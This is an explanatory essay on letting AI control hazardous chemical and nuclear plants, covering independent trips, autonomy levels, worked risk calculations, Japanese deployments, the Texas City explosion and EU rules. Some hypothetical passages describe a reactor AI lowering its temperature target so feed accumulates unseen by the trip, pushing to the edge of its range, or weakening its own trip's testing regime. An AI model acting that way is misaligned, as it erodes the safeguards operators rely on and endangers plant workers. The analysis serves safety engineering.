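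Bye reaches a similar position for nuclear plants. He starts from the three questions the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. He addresses the first two by confining and testing the AI, as he proposed for the tank-level controller, and relies on back-up safety systems to deal with the consequences. The safety claim can then rest on the conventional systems, even if nobody can show that the AI is safe.

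Bye's version of the argument is stricter than the bold one, because he wants confinement as well as a back-up. He also makes the answer depend on how severe the worst possible accident would be. A reactor run entirely by AI might be acceptable in a satellite, deep underground in a remote place or on the moon, but he expects that ordinary plants will still need some human oversight.

Adelard point out that if conventional equipment keeps every possible output safe, the same argument would justify letting a random number generator control the plant. UK nuclear operators have to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, so besides showing that no output is dangerous, they have to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional controller.

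### AI controllers in service

Closed-loop AI already runs some chemical plants, and most public information about it comes from the companies involved. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the control-system supplier began a joint project in August 2020 at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The AI controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions score best.

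The first field test lasted 35 days (840 hours), according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the AI had controlled the column for almost a year and that the plant would officially adopt it. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a trade-magazine account, reports that the AI held liquid levels steady, made better use of waste heat and resumed work after a routine shutdown without retraining. In 2026, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, presented the column as a practical blueprint for others.

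ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks developed a different system for a refinery in Kawasaki. The system first ran a butadiene extraction unit autonomously for two days, as Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) announced. ENEOS (2023) reported that the AI had run this unit continuously since January 2023, more economically and efficiently than manual operation.

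A second version has run the refinery's atmospheric distillation unit, which separates crude oil into fractions, since January 2024. It monitors 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world’s first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). ENEOS (2024) claims it keeps the unit stable even when the refinery switches crude oils. In August 2026, ENEOS's web page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still described both units as in regular operation under AI.

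Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known example outside heavy industry. According to a 2018 account by Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind, an AI in the cloud read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose new cooling settings. The data centre's own control system checked each command against limits set by the operators, who could leave AI control at any time. The companies claimed average energy savings of about 30%. Unlike a trip, which reacts to the state of the plant, this conventional software limits the AI's commands. The hazard is also much smaller than in a plant that could explode.

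The Japanese cases support closed-loop AI in hazardous plants better than they support the independence argument. They make it hard to argue that AI cannot control real process equipment for long periods. But steady levels and lower energy use show how well the AI controls a plant, and a company could report both even if its trips were poor. To support the independence argument, the companies would have to report which trips backed up the AI, whether those trips had their own sensors and valves, and how often they acted.

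The running times are also too short to establish the failure rates that matter. Even if the Kawasaki butadiene unit had no dangerous deviation between January 2023 and August 2026, by the rule of three ENEOS could be 95% confident only that the AI causes fewer than about 0.8 a year. That limit is eight times the rate that analysts assume for an ordinary control loop. The 840-hour test could rule out only rates above about 31 a year.

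### What the trip measures

A trip protects against an AI's errors only if it detects the danger without the AI's data or software. The reactor's trip meets this condition for overheating because it has its own probe. An alarm calculated by the AI would not meet it, nor would a trip that used the AI's temperature estimate. Markussen and colleagues add that the trip's measurements must cover the hazard, and a plant can fail this test even when every sensor is separate.

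Suppose the reactor's AI finds that a cooler vessel makes a purer product, and lowers the target temperature from 80°C to 65°C over two weeks. The trip guards against high temperature, so nothing happens. But the reaction slows as the vessel cools, and unreacted liquid builds up. If the reaction consumes a fixed share of this liquid each minute, the amount settles at:

unreacted liquid = feed rate ÷ share consumed per minute

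At 80°C, with a feed of 10 kg a minute and 20% of the unreacted feed consumed each minute, the vessel holds a steady 50 kg of unreacted feed. If the share consumed each minute halves with every 10°C of cooling, the vessel holds 100 kg at 70°C and about 140 kg at 65°C. As in the earlier stirrer example, the jacket can remove the heat from at most 100 kg reacting at once.

If the cooling pump then fails, the vessel warms up and the reaction accelerates. The trip closes the feed valve as designed, but the 140 kg already inside can still cause a runaway reaction. There would have been no sudden change to notice, because the target fell by only about 1°C a day and every reading stayed within its limit. A second trip that closed the feed when the vessel was too cold would prevent the build-up. Engineers will install one only if they realise that the AI might set the temperature that low, so they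 still have to study what the AI can do.

Where no sensor covers the dangerous condition, a person has to notice it and activate the protection. With 0.1 dangerous deviations a year and the usual assumption that a person's response reduces accidents tenfold, a manual shutdown would leave 0.01 accidents a year, while the automatic SIL 2 trip alone would leave 0.0005. Markussen and colleagues suggest that adding AI may require a company to replace manual activation with an automatic system that has more sensors and more complex logic. The company should include the cost of that system when it assesses whether the AI is worth adding.

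### A safe state and enough time

Stopping the reactor's feed is safe as long as little unreacted liquid has built up, but some equipment has no safe way to stop. Markussen and colleagues name the thrusters that hold a rig over its well and ballasting, which moves water between a rig's tanks to keep it stable. Stopping the ballast pumps leaves the rig with whatever tilt the AI gave it.

In drilling and lifting, too, a trip that only cuts the power could at times cause the accident it was meant to prevent. If a crane stops while its load hangs above a ship in heavy waves, the ship may rise into the load. If a drilling crew stops pumping fluid through a well, the pressure at the bottom falls, and gas may enter.

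These operations need an independent control function that can carry on the work, at least until the crane has landed its load or the crew has secured the well. It is more complex than a trip, and engineers have to show that it can take over from any state the AI might leave the equipment in. If a person has to start the function, they also have to notice the problem in time and be able to operate the function in the prevailing weather. The AI's authority then matters a great deal, because it determines how difficult the state at takeover can be.

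Even when a safe state exists, the plant has to reach it before the accident. The time available depends partly on what the AI controls. Suppose that the reactor runs away above 100°C and that the trip setting is 96°C. The feed valve takes one minute to close, and the liquid already inside then heats the vessel by another 1°C. An AI that moves only the cooling valve can heat the vessel by at most 2°C a minute:

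96 + 2 + 1 = 99°C

The trip works with 1°C to spare. If the company later lets the AI raise the feed as well, its worst combination of commands might heat the vessel by 4°C a minute:

96 + 4 + 1 = 101°C

Now the reactor runs away, although nobody has changed the trip. The company could lower the setting to 94°C, or install simple logic that caps the feed whenever the cooling is low. Bye's confinement would have exposed the problem by requiring engineers to list and test the new output. A company that relied only on having an independent trip might not have looked for the problem.

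### Shared equipment and hidden links

A trip with its own probe and logic can still depend on the AI through the valve. Suppose that the reactor's AI and its trip both use the same feed valve, and that in one dangerous deviation out of ten the cause is that this valve has stuck open. The trip cannot close it in those cases. Its average probability of failure is then:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.005) = 0.1045

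The trip has dropped from SIL 2 to just below SIL 1. An AI that adjusts the valve every few seconds might also wear it out sooner than an operator who moves it a few times a shift. A second valve used only for the trip would solve both problems.

Companies can also overlook shared equipment in the manual override. If the AI's own computer runs the screen with the reactor's "AI off" button, and that computer freezes with the water valve closed, pressing the button does nothing. This is why Markussen and colleagues do not count such an override as an independent barrier. A switch wired directly to the valve, or to a separate controller, would still work.

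Some links do not appear on the wiring diagram. Markussen and colleagues warn that an AI's analysis of plant data could become an argument for testing equipment less often. In the earlier calculation, annual tests gave the trip a PFD of 0.005. If an AI that monitors the trip persuades the company to test it every three years, hidden faults last three times as long on average:

0.01 per year × 1.5 years = 0.015

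The trip falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1 because of an AI that only gives advice and has no connection to any valve. Bye also asks whether confined systems have hidden links. He lists maintenance among the known ones, because maintenance mistakes can lie dormant until the plant needs the equipment. He does not think there is a fixed answer to when a system counts as confined.

A trip also depends on the demand rate staying close to what its designers assumed. An AI that maximises production may push the plant towards the trip setting if output is highest there. Markussen and colleagues want developers to train the AI not to challenge the limits, mainly to avoid needless shutdowns. The trip could also fail each time the plant approaches a limit, so an AI that can cause demands on the trip remains at usage level C however good the trip is.

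### Attacks through the AI's connection

A person who breaks into the plant's computers can cause a dangerous deviation and disable the trip at the same time, so the baseline calculation, which treats deviations and trip failures as independent, no longer applies. Suppose the chance of an attack that overheats the reactor and disables its trip is 1 in 1,000 each year. Such attacks would add 0.001 accidents a year, 20 times the baseline total, and making the trip's valve more reliable would not prevent them.

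AI can create new routes for such an attack. The fullest international guidance on this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance warns that attackers could manipulate an AI's data, model or software to bypass safety measures, and that some industrial devices now contain AI that may need an internet connection.

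CISA and its partners recommend that plants push data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection into the plant's network. The reactor's feed-rate adviser could work this way. The plant would send out its readings, the AI would display a recommendation on a separate screen, and the operator would type in the new rate. An attacker who took over the AI could still give bad advice but could not use it to reach the trip.

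A closed-loop AI outside the plant cannot use a one-way outbound connection because its commands have to get back in. The company can either run the AI inside the plant or allow a return path and check everything that passes through it. In this respect, a higher autonomy level brings its own risk. But the level is only a rough guide to that risk, since an advisory AI that a supplier can update over the internet may be more exposed than a controller with no outside connection.

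### When the autonomy setting is the safeguard

Plants don't always build the independent layer before the AI. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype at one of the French company Eramet's working mines. Dispatchers, who direct the mine's trucks and shovels, put questions to a language model, which passes them to specialised AI agents that analyse production data.

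The prototype's three autonomy settings let the AI make suggestions, act once a dispatcher approves, or act automatically within a limited set of reversible actions that people have authorised in advance. Staff can choose the setting separately for each agent and type of situation. The design also includes a separate layer of health and safety rules to check the AI's work, but this layer does not yet operate. Guerin and colleagues acknowledge that the referral of dangerous or irreversible actions to a person therefore depends on the autonomy settings.

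Suppose staff classify rerouting a truck as reversible and let the AI do it automatically. If the new route leads into an area where a crew is about to set off explosives, the change is no longer reversible in any useful sense. An independent rule that kept trucks out of blasting areas would stop the truck despite the mistaken setting. Without that rule, the mistaken setting alone would leave the truck unprotected.

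The present trial probably poses little danger. From April to June 2026 the prototype answered several dozen questions, and the four that Guerin and colleagues describe in detail were all about analysing performance. Conventional controllers still handle everything that needs a response within milliseconds. Guerin and colleagues report no controlled evaluation of safety, so the trial cannot show how well the settings would work if the AI had more to do.

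Adelard give a more general reason why the level still matters. To show that an AI cannot affect a safety function, engineers have to identify everything the AI might do, which becomes harder as its autonomy increases. They therefore cannot ignore the AI's behaviour, as the bold argument would allow, because they have to understand it to establish that the protection is independent. This is less of a problem for a trip on a single measured limit, because engineers can examine the trip directly. They still have to ask whether the AI could harm the reactor in a way that the trip does not measure, as it did by cooling the vessel.

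CISA and its partners do not treat back-up equipment as a replacement for human control. In voluntary guidance, they advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators know about it, and suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must step in.

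A company could apply both kinds of protection one hazard at a time. On the reactor, the AI might adjust the cooling freely between 75°C and 85°C, where a fast, separate trip protects against overheating. It would need an engineer's approval to set a lower target until the company had installed a low-temperature trip. The same AI would have two levels of autonomy over the same valve, depending on which hazards the plant's other equipment can stop.

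## How risk changes while the level stays the same

Suppose the reactor's AI may hold the temperature anywhere between 75°C and 85°C without asking anyone. Its authority and autonomy level stay the same all year, but the risk can change because the baseline of 0.00005 accidents a year depends on how often dangerous deviations occur, how often the operator fails to correct them and how often the trip fails.

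### Three changes to the baseline

If the company scores the AI on output, the AI will tend to work at the warm end of its range, where the reaction is faster and the vessel can take more feed. This leaves less room for disturbances. Suppose disturbances become ten times rarer with every 5°C of size, and that one large enough to endanger the reactor at 80°C comes once in ten years. At 85°C a smaller disturbance is enough, and one of that size comes every year. The accident rate becomes:

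1 per year × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year

The risk has risen tenfold, although the AI has never left its approved range.

An alarm flood can have the same effect, because the operator's failure probability rises from 0.1 to 1 if hundreds of alarms hide the one that matters. Bypassing the trip (disconnecting it for testing or repair) has the much larger effect calculated earlier.

| Condition | Dangerous deviations a year | Operator's failure probability | Trip's PFD | Accidents a year | Added by eight hours |
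|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | None |
| AI runs at 85°C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000004 |
| Alarm flood | 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000004 |
| Trip bypassed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000009 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0009 |

All three conditions together multiply the risk by 20,000, compared with 200 for the bypass alone. The AI's autonomy and usage levels are the same in every row.

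### Momentary and average risk

The rate of one accident a year applies only while all three conditions last. Like the earlier four-hour trip test, a short bypass adds little to the year's total. Eight hours of bypass alone add 0.000009 expected accidents, less than a fifth of the yearly baseline. If the other two conditions last throughout the same eight hours, the three together add 0.0009, as much as 18 years at the baseline rate. A company can therefore use the yearly average to justify a short bypass only if it knows what else is happening at the time.

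Averages can also mislead when bad conditions arrive together. Suppose alarm floods take up 1% of the year. If deviations were equally likely at all times, floods would raise the yearly risk by only 9%. But floods usually happen when the plant is already upset. If half of all dangerous deviations occur during that 1% of the year, the operator's average failure probability is:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55

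The accident rate is then 5.5 times the baseline, even though the operator has a clear screen 99% of the time.

Safeguards that share a bad sensor fail together, so the company cannot multiply their failure probabilities, and separate probes do not remove the problem entirely. Suppose a technician calibrates the probes for the cooling loop, the alarm and the trip against one faulty reference, so that all three read low, and that this causes one dangerous deviation in 100. The alarm and the trip both fail in that one, and the accident rate becomes:

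0.1 per year × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.005) = 0.00105 per year

This is 21 times the baseline, and nearly all of it comes from the faulty reference.

### Other causes

Start-up and shutdown create conditions that are rare in normal running. If start-ups fill 1% of the year but dangerous deviations are 50 times as frequent during them, about a third of all dangerous deviations happen then. Some trips also need a bypass during start-up. A low-flow trip, for example, would otherwise stop a pump before any flow could develop. An AI trained on years of steady production has had few examples of start-up or shutdown to learn from.

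Sensors wear gradually. If the temperature probe comes to read 2°C low, an AI aiming for 85°C will hold the reactor at 87°C. Under the earlier assumption about disturbances, dangerous deviations would again become about 2.5 times as frequent, although every reading would look normal.

Data drift means that the inputs an AI receives in service come to differ from those in its training data. Adelard point out that it is not enough to specify the limits of the inputs, because an AI's performance also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose the feed-rate adviser makes a hazardous recommendation in 0.1% of cases with one catalyst and 2% with another, and that engineers tested it on a mixture of 95% and 5%:

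(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.02) = 0.00195

If the plant later uses the two catalysts equally, the error rate rises to about 0.0105, more than five times the original rate, even though the model has not changed and the engineers had tested it on both catalysts. Adelard note that training an AI on a wider range of data can make it more resilient to such shifts but may make it less accurate in ordinary conditions.

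Updating a model usually requires more retesting than repairing conventional software, where engineers can usually work out which functions a change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. Adelard says that even the order of the training data can significantly affect a model, so almost any retraining calls for complete revalidation. If revalidation finds new errors, the company may also have to repeat its hazard analysis.

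Staffing affects the operator's part of the calculation. If a company gives the reactor's operator a second unit to look after, and the operator is away from the screen 20% of the time, the chance of no correct response is:

(0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28

The risk nearly triples. The company thought one person could run both units, possibly because an AI made the job look easier.

### The Texas City start-up

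An accident that involved no AI shows how several of these changes can combine. On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), workers were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out, because an operator had closed the valve that the start-up procedure required them to use. The tower overfilled, and relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with an open stack. The liquid shot out of the stack into the air, and the vapour ignited.

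The operators did not see the level rise because the tower's level instrument covered only the bottom few metres. It worked by weighing a body that hung in the liquid and became lighter as the liquid covered it. Once the liquid covered the whole body, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. Heating made the liquid less dense, so the displayed level fell while the tower was filling.

CSB later tested the instrument and found that, when submerged, it would read 100% in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. The hot liquid at the base of the tower had a relative density of about 0.55:

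0.55 ÷ 0.705 = 78%

The control system showed 78% at 1:04 p.m., which meant 2.4 metres of liquid. The true level was 48 metres. Nobody had updated the instrument's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was part of a different process and held a different liquid.

The other safeguards had also deteriorated. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. Workers had reported several times in the two years before the accident that it did not work, and maintenance workers said that repairs recorded as finished had never been completed. Dirt covered the sight glass meant for checking the level by eye. Leaking isolation valves had hindered work on the level instrument, the alarm and the sight glass, so one maintenance problem weakened three apparently separate checks. The tower had no automatic device to prevent overfilling.

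Staff were also working in worse conditions than the procedures were written for. Operators were probably fatigued after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 consecutive days. BP did not assign an extra control-room operator for the start-up, although a staffing assessment had recommended one. The refinery's central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight.

In 15 of the previous 19 start-ups, the liquid had risen above the instrument's range, and in eight it had stayed there for more than an hour. BP did not investigate any of these events. The tower had never filled as high in those start-ups as it did on the day of the accident, which may have made the high levels seem normal.

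An autonomy level for the control system would not have shown any of this. An AI that relied on the level instrument might not have prevented the accident either, since it would have received the same false reading. A simple calculation of the difference between the liquid entering and leaving would have revealed the overfilling, but CSB found that the control-room display did not give operators adequate information about this imbalance.

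### What models built after the accident can show

Several researchers have asked whether a risk assessment could have predicted the accident. In *Integrating Recursive Operability Analysis with Different Risk Assessment Methods*, Barozzi, Melchiore and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the unit and analysed it in normal operation. They estimated that three dangerous events each had a yearly probability between 0.000024 and 0.000037, slightly below the baseline for the reactor. They judged the protection well designed, at least in theory. But their method did not identify complete overfilling of the tower as a critical accident.

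Their release scenario was also far milder than the real one. They modelled a 2-centimetre hole in the tower, which produced a flammable cloud that reached only about 10 metres. The victims of the real accident were in and around trailers, the nearest of which was 37 metres from the drum.

Barozzi and colleagues conclude that complete overfilling should be so rare that a standard assessment could hardly predict it. This is hard to reconcile with the record of earlier start-ups, probably because they assessed steady operation with working protection, whereas the accident happened during a start-up with several safeguards out of order. Their result suggests that a calculation can be reassuring because it describes the wrong conditions.

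Schmitz, Reniers and Swuste (2021), in *Predicting major hazard accidents by monitoring their barrier systems*, tried to measure how far the protection had declined. They compare the risk reduction that the safeguards provide on a given day with the reduction in their design, using logarithms so that each factor of ten counts equally. On the reactor, the operator reduces risk by a factor of 10 and the trip by a factor of 200, or 2,000 in total. With the trip bypassed, only the factor of 10 remains:

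log 10 ÷ log 2,000 = 30%

An alarm flood would leave the indicator at 70%. At Texas City, Schmitz and colleagues gave the level instrument no credit because its range was limited and its reading was misleading. They also noted that the four alarms were not fully independent, since all relied on the same control-room operator. The indicator would be useful for maintenance decisions, but it would not show the risk added by the optimiser on the reactor. Running at 85°C raises the risk tenfold, but the indicator stays at 100% because both safeguards still work as designed.

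A method that learns from near misses could catch this kind of change. Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt (2010), in *Modelling of BP Texas City refinery accident using dynamic risk assessment approach*, used Bayesian updating, which revises an initial estimate as new events occur. In an illustrative version, analysts might begin by expecting a high level in one start-up out of ten and give that estimate as much weight as ten observed start-ups. After 15 high levels in 19 start-ups, the revised estimate is:

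(1 + 15) ÷ (10 + 19) = 0.55

Problems were expected in one start-up out of ten, and the figure has risen to more than half. Kalantarnia and colleagues say that their approach can use near misses to predict how likely an event is in the next period. Schmitz and colleagues go further and claim that BP could have foreseen the accident by monitoring its safeguards and organisation.

In both studies, the researchers knew which unit had exploded and which records to examine, an advantage BP's managers did not have. The studies can show that warning signs existed and that a method could have combined them, but not how often the method would raise a false alarm at plants that never have an accident. Suppose one unit in 1,000 is heading for disaster and a method flags it, but also flags 5% of the others. Managers would then receive about 50 false warnings for each real one. To measure the false alarm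 rate, researchers would have to run the method at many plants and record its predictions before they knew the outcome.

### What existing procedures already catch

Functional-safety engineers could reply that, under their standards, a design calculation has never been permanent. Companies formally review the risks before they alter a process, a procedure called management of change. They require authorisation for a bypass, and IEC 61511 also calls for compensating measures and a time limit. They regularly proof-test the trip to find hidden faults. US rules require companies to reassess the hazards of each covered process at least every five years, and IEC 61511 calls for them to compare the number of demands on a trip with the number they assumed in the design.

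This reply is convincing for bypassing the reactor's trip. A good permit would prevent technicians from disconnecting the trip during an alarm flood, and could require them to return the AI to 80°C first. The reply is less convincing for gradual changes. When the AI moves to 85°C, demands on the trip rise from one every 100 years to one every ten, so a single reactor could run for years before anyone noticed a difference.

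Counting dangerous deviations gives an earlier warning. The chance of two or more within three years is about 4% at the baseline and about 80% with the AI at 85°C. A company that investigated the second deviation would probably find the cause, but it would have to count deviations over several years and not treat each as an isolated event.

Proof tests reveal only some faults. The drum at Texas City had a high-level alarm that should have sounded when a float rose. Technicians tested it every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a metal rod. CSB found a hole in the float that could have kept it from rising in liquid, but the rod test could not have detected the hole.

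The same weakness would affect the reactor's trip. Its PFD of 0.005 assumes that the annual test finds every hidden fault. If the test finds only 80% of them, and the rest remain until the company replaces the equipment after ten years, the PFD becomes:

(0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.01 × 5) = 0.014

The trip has fallen from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though it passes every test.

Management of change also depends on someone recognising a change. US rules exempt a "replacement in kind", meaning a new part that meets the same specification as the old one. In 1997, before BP took over from Amoco, the Texas City refinery classed a narrower stack on the drum as a replacement in kind, although the diameter affects how vapour disperses. Staff also altered the start-up procedure several times without a review.

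US federal workplace-safety rules do not require a management-of-change review for changes to staffing, organisation or policy, such as budget cuts, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (March 2025). CSB thinks the 2005 explosion would have been less likely if BP had reviewed such changes. Its recommendation to extend the rules to cover them was still open 20 years after the explosion.

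### How nuclear plants recalculate risk

Nuclear plants manage out-of-service equipment more systematically, through a process called configuration risk management. The NRC's maintenance rule requires operators to assess and manage the added risk before doing maintenance. Many plants use software that recalculates the frequency of reactor core damage based on which equipment is currently available.

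NUMARC 93-01, the US industry's guidance on the rule, covers both momentary and accumulated risk. It calls for careful consideration before a plant voluntarily enters a condition with a core-damage frequency above 10⁻³ a year. It also says that a plant should not normally choose a condition that adds more than 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage, and should take special precautions if the condition adds more than 10⁻⁶. If removing a pump from service raised the frequency from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ a year, the added probability would reach 10⁻⁶ after about four days.

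A chemical company could borrow the two limits. Suppose it allowed no more than 0.01 accidents a year at any moment and no more than 0.00001 accidents from any one job. An eight-hour bypass of the reactor's trip would just meet both limits if the AI were running the reactor at 80°C, but would exceed each about tenfold at 85°C. The AI's operating point would therefore determine whether the technicians could start work, even though the AI's permission had not changed.

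Configuration software tracks only whether equipment is in service. A model that has become less accurate is still in service, and an operator who has stopped checking its recommendations is still on duty. Engineers could add these conditions to the risk calculation only if they could measure them.

### Which AI changes prompt a review

The usual procedures would catch some changes around the reactor's AI and probably miss others.

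| Change | Procedure that should catch it | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers connect the AI to another valve | Management of change | Small, because the change is visible |
| Technicians bypass the trip | Bypass permit | The permit may not ask where the AI is running the reactor |
| The supplier installs a retrained model | Management of change | Staff may treat it as a routine update |
| The AI moves to the edge of its approved range | Review of deviations and trip demands | The review may take years to show a difference |
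| A raw material varies within its specification | None | The material still passes every check |
| The AI's probe drifts | Calibration | The AI relies on the wrong reading until then |
| The company removes an operator's post | Management of change, if company policy covers staffing | US rules do not require it |
| Operators stop checking recommendations | None | Nobody decided to make the change |

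A retrained model may have the same name, inputs, outputs and screen as the old one, so a busy maintenance department could treat it as a replacement in kind. If Adelard are right about revalidation, that is a mistake even when the supplier intended only to fix one error.

Companies could close several of these gaps while keeping their existing procedures. They could require a review whenever the average temperature at which the AI runs the process moves by more than 2°C, and compare the mixture of catalysts each month with the mixture in the test data. They could also treat every new version of a model as a modification. Loss of attention is harder to detect, because how often the operator accepts the AI's recommendations is a poor measure of it on its own.

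### Change after approval in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

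This exception would let a provider plan for retraining. Adelard has doubts about assuring models that keep learning, so a provider could more plausibly commit to limits on the model's actions and error rate, and test each version against them, than predict each change.

The definition covers changes to the AI system, so it would exclude most of the changes that raised the reactor's risk, such as the drifting probe, the new catalyst mixture and the bypassed trip. The Act's other duties may still apply, including monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) list in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. The paper also explains that the Act allows fully automated operation but requires designs that let people oversee a high-risk system throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes limits that the system cannot override and overseers with the necessary competence,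 training and authority.

These duties could help if a plant's operator has become too busy to supervise the AI, but they do not require anyone to recalculate the accident rate. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that companies should not fix the form of oversight at design time, and that an AI may need to switch between forms as the task and risk change. Their paper does not test this on a plant.

The Act may not cover the reactor's AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemical production generally. The AI could still be high-risk if it served as a safety component in certain products that other EU laws regulate. A feed-rate adviser that the company treats as ordinary production software might meet neither condition, even though its advice can raise the demand on the trip.

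The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, according to *AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025). The regulation permits AI in safety functions and uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machines that change how they act through learning. The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment any hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution, and the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The regulation also has its own definition of a substantial modification, which covers unplanned physical or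 digital changes that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require new protective measures.

The machinery rules require manufacturers to consider how a machine will learn before they sell it. They are less helpful when the machine stays the same and its surroundings change. Di Paco and colleagues built a prototype that detects one such change, the removal of a guard, which manufacturers usually address with a written warning in the manual. Cameras and radio tags monitor a lathe and a robot, and software with fixed if-then rules raises an alarm or stops the machines if, for example, the lathe is running automatically with its door open. The software does not learn, so engineers can inspect every rule, but it can detect only the missing safeguards that somebody has listed.
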